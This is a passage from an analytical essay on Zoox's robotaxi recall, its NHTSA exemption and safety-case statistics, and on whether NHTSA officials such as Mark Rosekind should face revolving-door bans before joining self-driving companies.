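By Rosekind's definition this was reactive safety, because Zoox fixed the problem after a vehicle had driven into the scene. But it also fits his 2016 argument about learning across a fleet, because every vehicle had new software 25 days after one made a mistake. Zoox's review found no other similar event. The brakes and steering evidently worked, so the problem was not a lack of the hardware backups of 2021.

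Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, discussed the incident with Fox Business that August and said that autonomous vehicles need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*).

### Permission to charge fares

The demonstration exemption did not let Zoox charge fares. The company had applied for a general exemption in August 2025, and NHTSA received 120 responses to its request for comments, according to the Federal Register. The agency granted the general exemption two weeks after the smoke recall.

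The legal ground was that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a car meeting all the standards. Rosekind had rejected equal safety as a goal in 2016, but he was comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, while this test compares two vehicles.

NHTSA's exemption requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. "We have the ability to pull the exemption if we see major safety issues," NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison said in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026).

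Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, six years after the launch date it had given in 2018. In November, Las Vegas was still the only city where it ran a commercial service, according to Herger's *Zoox Begins Tests in Atlanta* (2026). Selected early riders could use the service in San Francisco, and Zoox was testing in Miami, Austin and Atlanta.

### How the safety case adds up risk

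When the paid rides began, Zoox published the framework of its safety case, a structured argument that its robotaxis are safe enough to carry the public. The company estimates how many miles the robotaxis will drive per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The estimates must meet Zoox's targets before it releases new software, changes the hardware or revises its operating procedures.

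The estimates combine the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operation of the fleet, including mistakes by remote staff. In an invented example, if software errors caused five injuries in 10 million miles, and hardware faults and staff mistakes caused one each, the total would be seven, or about one injury every 1.4 million miles.

Most of the evidence about the software comes from simulation. Zoox searches for the situations most likely to produce a simulated collision and tests variations of them. Because this search favors dangerous situations, Zoox weights the results by how often its real vehicles encounter them. It also runs the new software on recordings of real drives, and uses a closed course to stage scenes that are hard to simulate. Human drivers supervise the software in converted test cars on the road.

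For the human benchmark, Zoox uses federal data on crashes, deaths and miles driven. It separates the data by road speed and weights them to match the roads its robotaxis use. If human drivers had four collisions per million miles on slow streets and two on faster roads, and the robotaxis did three-quarters of their driving on slow streets, the benchmark would be 3.5 collisions per million miles. This weighting partly corrects for a company's choice of where its cars drive. Zoox does not describe any adjustment for drunk or distracted drivers, so its benchmark probably includes their crashes.

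Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than this benchmark. It admits that a measure based on likelihood and severity can miss rare emergencies, so it tests some of these separately. In those tests, the robotaxi only has to match a competent human driver.

The software with the smoke problem had been on the road since 23 April. If Zoox was already using this process then, its checks did not catch the problem.

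### What 3 million miles can show

Zoox had driven about 3 million miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*. Suppose nobody died during those miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of no deaths in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which happens when *rm* is about 3. For 3 million miles, that bound is about one death per million miles.

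Autonomous Vehicle International gives the human baseline from RAND's 2017 report as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the upper bound is roughly 90 times the human rate. Driving 3 million miles without a death would therefore not show whether Zoox's robotaxis are much safer than human drivers or many times more dangerous.

Zoox would need about 275 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to the human rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Showing that the robotaxis were twice as safe, the lowest improvement Rosekind suggested in 2016, would take 550 million death-free miles. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet of 105 would need more than 50 years to reach 275 million. A fleet of 2,500, the exemption's yearly limit, would need a little over two. These figures use the national death rate. The rate on slower city streets could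 be lower, in which case Zoox would need even more miles.

Zoox therefore has to rely on predictions and on less serious crashes, which happen more often. For a type of crash that human drivers have once every million miles, 3 million miles without one would be just enough to show that Zoox's cars match human drivers. But a good record on minor collisions does not guarantee a good record on deaths, because the rare situations that kill people may be the ones the software handles badly.

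Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice-president for system design, told Axios that the company had to rely on simulation and analysis "rather than just driving a lot of miles". Zoox's robotaxi has no controls for a human test driver, whereas Waymo covered millions of supervised miles before it removed the driver. Hommes said that Zoox began with a small fleet, compared the fleet's record with the predictions and now had "quite a high confidence" in them.

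This only partly explains Zoox's choice. The company also has converted cars with human drivers, and could have used them to drive more supervised miles with the same software, although they handle differently from the robotaxi. Also, 3 million miles can test its predictions for common collisions but can hardly test those for deaths.

In *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall*, Popa (2026) found the engineering "specific enough to argue with", but objected that Zoox neither defines "significantly" nor discloses the figure its fleet has reached. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the target is or by what margin the robotaxis meet it. Axios added that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

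Waymo, which has driven well over 100 million miles, publishes its measured crash rates next to human benchmarks, with margins of error. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These are also a company's own calculations, but they give outsiders a result to check. Zoox has driven too few miles to make this comparison for deaths, but it could start with minor collisions.

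## Whether regulators should join the companies they regulated

In May 2016, four months before the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy came out, Consumer Watchdog asked Rosekind and his superior, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx, to promise that for seven years after leaving government they would not work for a developer of self-driving cars as an employee, consultant or lawyer. Without that promise, Consumer Watchdog (2016) wrote, the public would suspect them of shaping the policy with their next jobs in mind.

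The letter followed news that David Strickland, an earlier head of NHTSA, would be counsel and spokesman for a coalition of Google, Lyft, Uber, Ford and Volvo. The news emerged on the eve of a public meeting about self-driving cars, where Strickland spoke for the coalition in front of people who had once worked for him.

In July the group and its allies wrote to President Obama. Their letter, as summarised in Consumer Watchdog's *Safety Advocates Decry 'Undue Haste' In Putting Self-Driving Cars On Road* (2016), mainly criticised the lack of enforceable rules, but the group later said they had also asked Obama to obtain the pledge. It wrote to him again in September. Consumer Watchdog said that "so far, there has been no response" to its request to Foxx and Rosekind.

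Zoox announced Rosekind's appointment the following April, and Consumer Watchdog attacked it the next day. The group's *Former NHTSA Chief Rosekind's Move to Robot Car Company Zoox* differs from its earlier account. It says of the two officials, "They refused," and places the refusal before the July appeal. This contradicts the September letter unless "refused" means that they never answered.

Rosekind does not appear to have replied publicly, and a reporter could not reach him when the story broke. Zoox did not directly address the timing. The company said it had been one of thousands of participants in an open discussion of the policy and that hiring Rosekind was about saving lives, according to a news story Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Consumer Group Calls Foul After Former Highway Safety Chief Joins Self-Driving Car*. Foxx praised the appointment in Zoox's announcement.

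The campaigners made three charges, which need different evidence. The first is that the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient while they are still in office. The second is that former officials can sway their old colleagues. The third is that moves from regulator to industry damage public trust even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### Did the prospect of a job soften the policy?

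John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog claimed that Rosekind "was shopping his resume" to self-driving companies while NHTSA was drafting the policy. The group named no company, date or document in its release to support this. The appointment doesn't prove the claim either, because Zoox announced the hire more than two months after Rosekind left NHTSA, and the talks could have begun in that time.

If Simpson was right, Rosekind should have withdrawn from work on the policy. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal officials from working on matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. The ethics rules apply earlier. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Seeking Future Employment and Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) counts sending a company a résumé as seeking employment. The official must then stay out of that company's cases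 and out of policy that affects its whole industry. In the department's example, a NHTSA employee with an upcoming interview at a carmaker should not work on a proposed seat-belt rule.

Senior officials must also notify an ethics official within three business days of starting job negotiations, a requirement Congress introduced in 2012. A notice from Rosekind dated before September 2016 would strongly support Simpson's claim, as would a written recusal. The lack of a notice would not clear him, because officials do not have to file one merely for sending a résumé. His correspondence with Zoox and other companies would be better evidence, especially the date of first contact. The official paperwork may no longer exist, since agencies must keep many ethics records for only six years.

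The policy doesn't settle whether Rosekind was trying to please a future employer. It was voluntary, which suited companies that wanted to get on with testing. But it also raised the possibility of requiring government approval before sale, which would have been an odd way to please a start-up that had not yet sold a ride. He had also preferred a voluntary agreement on automatic braking, so his voluntary approach to self-driving cars needs no special explanation.

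Research on other agencies gives conflicting answers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% later joined private law firms. If they had been trying to impress future employers, one might expect them to have gone easy on defendants.

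On average, SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than the others. Compared with joining the median firm for this kind of work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. One explanation is that winning big cases demonstrates skills that defence firms will pay for. There was some evidence the other way, since certain results were weaker among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

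*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found leniency among patent examiners, the government employees who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications. The study covered more than a million applications, which the patent office assigns roughly at random within each technical field, so examiners could not easily choose to review the strongest applications from firms they favoured. The data also made it possible to compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

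Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, which suggests that they were trying to preserve their job prospects in a place where they wanted to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common but rough measure of quality.

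The difference probably depends on what impresses the future employer. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC may want the prosecutor who was hardest to beat, whereas a patent firm benefits when an examiner approves its applications. Rosekind's position was closer to the examiner's, because self-driving companies stood to gain from light regulation. But an examiner can favour a single firm, while Rosekind's policy applied to every developer, including the 27 companies that had permits to test in California by April 2017, so any favour to Zoox would also have helped its competitors. He may still have wanted to be on good terms with the whole industry. But strict rules might have made a former regulator more valuable to a company that had to comply with them.

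Neither study covered agency heads or the drafting of policy, and deHaan and colleagues explicitly excluded both. Even for the SEC, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*. The research shows only that the charge against Rosekind is plausible.

### Influence over former colleagues

US law lets a regulator join a company he regulated but restricts what he may do there. Under 18 U.S.C. 207, Rosekind could not represent anyone before any part of the Transportation Department for a year after he left office. For two years he could not represent anyone in specific cases that had been pending under him in his last year, such as an investigation of a named company. If he had worked on such a case personally and substantially, the ban was permanent.

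Because general policy does not count as a specific case, from January 2018 the statute allowed Rosekind to lobby NHTSA about the policy he had issued. He could also advise Zoox behind the scenes from his first day, provided he disclosed no confidential information. Under the department's guidance, a former employee may tell the new employer which official to call.

The ethics pledge in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13490* (2009) extended the one-year ban on contacts to two years. It also prohibited lobbying of senior officials for the rest of the administration, which had almost no effect on someone who left at the very end. President Trump revoked the order on 28 January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2017). Appointees had signed the pledge as a contract, so it is unclear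 whether the revocation released those who had already left.

This matters for one document, the safety report that Rosekind co-wrote and Zoox sent to NHTSA in December 2018. His one-year ban was over by then, but two years had not quite passed since he left the agency. Sending the report was probably allowed anyway, because the restrictions cover attempts to influence the government, such as asking for a ruling or a benefit, and the report contained no requests.

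NHTSA also did not obviously go easy on Zoox, since it opened a formal inquiry into the company's certification. But Rosekind left Zoox in 2022, the year the dispute began, so this is a poor test of his influence. Other people who made the same move provide better evidence.

### What the 2011 audit tested

In February 2010 two senators asked the department's internal watchdog whether former NHTSA officials working for carmakers were influencing safety investigations. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2011) identified 40 people who had left NHTSA for the industry or related work since 1984, and 23 who had come from the industry in the previous 11 years or so. It reviewed 65 defect investigations in two groups:

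- All 19 cases in which six current investigators had examined a former employer. Ten ended in a recall or other action by the manufacturer.
- A random sample of 46 cases, out of 59, involving four carmakers that employed or had hired the law firms of six former NHTSA officials. Of these, 24 ended in a recall or other action.

Former officials had written to NHTSA or met its staff in six of the 46 cases. The auditors found no evidence that the former officials had changed the outcome, and no statistical difference from the way NHTSA handled other cases. They also interviewed 18 current employees of the defects office, none of whom could recall improper pressure that had swayed a decision. However, the auditors found that two people from the industry had worked on cases involving their former employers during their first year at NHTSA, when they should not have.

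Consumer Watchdog used this audit in its campaign but got part of it wrong. In a 2016 letter, it wrote that "23 auto industry executives moved into top NHTSA jobs". The audit's table shows that they were mostly engineers and technical specialists. One became a director, two had supervisory posts, and none worked in the administrator's office. The group was right about officials leaving NHTSA for the industry, who included four administrators, two deputy administrators and two chief counsels.

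The audit is somewhat reassuring about ordinary defect cases, but it has limits. Former officials took part in only six cases, so the auditors could have missed even a fairly large effect, and comparing all 46 with other investigations would have diluted it further. Investigators might also be reluctant to tell an auditor that an old colleague had swayed them, if they realised it at all. The auditors looked only at defect investigations and not at how NHTSA writes policy, which was what the campaigners complained about in Rosekind's case.

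### The former officials at Toyota

The senators made their request during a scandal over Toyotas that accelerated without warning. ABC News' *Revolving Door* (2010) reported that in early 2004 a NHTSA investigator, Scott Yon, had met two former colleagues who now worked for Toyota and discussed with them how much the investigation should cover. One of the two, Chris Santucci, had left the agency only six months earlier.

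NHTSA then excluded incidents that lasted longer than a second or two and those in which the driver had tried to brake. That removed 26 of the 37 initial complaints, including 25 that involved an accident. Four months later the agency closed the investigation without identifying a defect trend. Santucci testified that the discussion had "worked out well for both the agency and Toyota".

This kind of influence would be hard to find by checking whether investigators had good reasons to close a case, because closing it may look reasonable once the most serious complaints are out of the file. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety told Overby in *Did A Federal Safety Agency Help General Motors Avoid A Recall*, "What you're not going to find are footprints where they did something illegal."

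Still, the reports don't prove that the former officials at Toyota changed the outcome. NHTSA might have narrowed the investigation anyway. According to ProPublica's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Santucci and another former NHTSA employee, Christopher Tinto, "helped quash" at least four investigations. NHTSA had opened eight investigations since 2003 and closed five without finding a defect. The claim is based on the two men's work on Toyota's responses in four of those five. Judging whether their involvement made closure more likely would also require knowing how many of the other three they worked on.

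Foxx's predecessor, Ray LaHood, told Congress that the two men did not appear to have broken the law. Santucci had handled two Toyota matters at NHTSA, but neither concerned sudden acceleration. Stricter rules applied to Rosekind. He could not have held such a meeting for Zoox during his first year, though he could legally have prepared a colleague to go instead.

### The cost to public trust

Zoox had a good reason to hire someone who knew both safety science and the regulator, but the complaint about trust still applies, even if Rosekind never thought about a job until he had left office. Anyone who disliked the policy could now point out that the man who issued it worked for a company it covered, and that its principal author worked for General Motors.

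There is little direct evidence of how much Rosekind's move reduced public trust. Consumer Watchdog said consumers could have "no confidence" in the policy, but it had opposed the policy before he joined Zoox, so its reaction is weak evidence of what the public thought. The concern is still reasonable, because the policy had no pass mark and people had to trust NHTSA to notice if a company's safety work was inadequate. An enforceable standard would have depended less on anyone's good faith.

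Rosekind and Zoox could easily have reduced the damage by saying when they first discussed a job. If the talks began after he left NHTSA, disclosing the date would have rebutted Simpson's most serious allegation.

### The others who moved

Rosekind was one of several NHTSA officials who went to work for the industry. Ron Medford, a former deputy head of the agency, became safety director of Google's self-driving project. Kevin Vincent, the chief counsel before Hemmersbaugh, went to the electric car start-up Faraday Future, as Fortune reported. Late in 2018 Uber hired Nat Beuse, who ran NHTSA's vehicle safety research and had received a copy of the original letter asking for the seven-year pledge. Consumer Watchdog counted Beuse as at least the sixth senior safety official to join a developer of self-driving cars.

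The group's count included Deborah Hersman, the National Safety Council president who had testified alongside Rosekind in 2016 and who became Waymo's chief safety officer. She is a much weaker example of a regulator joining a company it regulated, because the agency she had chaired, the National Transportation Safety Board, cannot write rules, and she had left it more than four years earlier. Hemmersbaugh is a stronger example than Rosekind in one respect, because he went to General Motors in the month the administration ended.

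The moves continued under the next administration. FreightWaves' *C-suite revolving door* counted at least seven senior federal officials who joined self-driving companies, mostly in trucking, within about a year in 2020 and 2021. Elaine Chao, who had succeeded Foxx as transportation secretary, joined the board of the self-driving truck company Embark. Robert Sumwalt, another former chair of the accident board, defended the officials, saying the idea of them "chumming up to industry never crossed my mind". But in 2018 he had criticised NHTSA for letting manufacturers define safety for themselves.

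Jonathan Morrison was NHTSA's chief counsel in the first Trump administration, spent four years at Apple, and returned in 2025 to run the agency. Apple had reportedly been developing a self-driving car but largely ended the effort in 2024. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Morrison declined to describe his work at Apple because of non-disclosure agreements, and said he had not asked the company to release him from them. According to Schwenk's *Self-Driving Cars Will Be Regulated by an Industry Insider*, he was allowed to keep his Apple stock. Morrison led NHTSA when it allowed Zoox to charge fares in 2026. Apple had no obvious stake in that decision if its project was over, but senators confirmed Morrison without knowing what he had worked on there.

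### Is seven years too long?

A seven-year ban would have kept Rosekind out of the industry until January 2024. He would have missed his entire time at Zoox, in return for about two years at NHTSA. Other restrictions are shorter or narrower:

| Rule or proposal | Length | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute, for senior officials | 1 year | Representing others before the former agency or department |
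| Obama's ethics pledge | 2 years | The same kind of contact |
| Senator Barbara Boxer's 2010 bill | 3 years | Working for or representing a vehicle company on NHTSA matters |
| Trump's 2017 ethics pledge | 5 years | Lobbying the former agency, including preparing for it |
| Consumer Watchdog's pledge | 7 years | Any work for a self-driving developer |

Joan Claybrook, the former NHTSA head who later joined the campaign against Rosekind's policy, supported the three-year bill. In *Prepared Statement of Joan Claybrook* (2010), she called it "very reasonable" and argued that the prospect of industry jobs led staff to try to please companies. Trump's pledge covered strategy work as well as meetings, according to the National Law Review, so it also covered some of the behind-the-scenes help that the statute allows.

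A long ban would remove most of the temptation to please a future employer, and by the time an official could join a company, many of his contacts would have moved on. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule about who advised whom in private.

But it would make public service less attractive to the people NHTSA most needs. Someone who understands automated driving can usually earn more in the industry, and may not accept a short government post that closes off that career for seven years. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism, but warned that their results did not by themselves justify a cooling-off period, because restrictions could deter talented recruits and the hope of a better job might make staff work harder. Deterring recruits would be especially harmful to NHTSA, which by July 2025 had lost 27.8% of its employees through a government resignation programme.

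Companies also need people who take safety seriously and understand the rules. If Rosekind's experience made Zoox's vehicles safer, a ban on such moves would have harmed the public too, although nobody outside the company can measure how much difference he made.

Seven years therefore looks too long for a ban on all employment, especially since nobody has shown that it would work better than three. A two- or three-year ban on helping a company with business before the former agency, including behind the scenes, would more directly address what happened at Toyota. It would have let Rosekind work on vehicle safety at Zoox but not on its dealings with NHTSA. This narrower ban would do less to reduce officials' temptation to please the industry while in office. To address that, the department could publish senior officials' job-negotiation notices and recusals when they leave. Those records would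 have given Rosekind and his critics better evidence than a press release.
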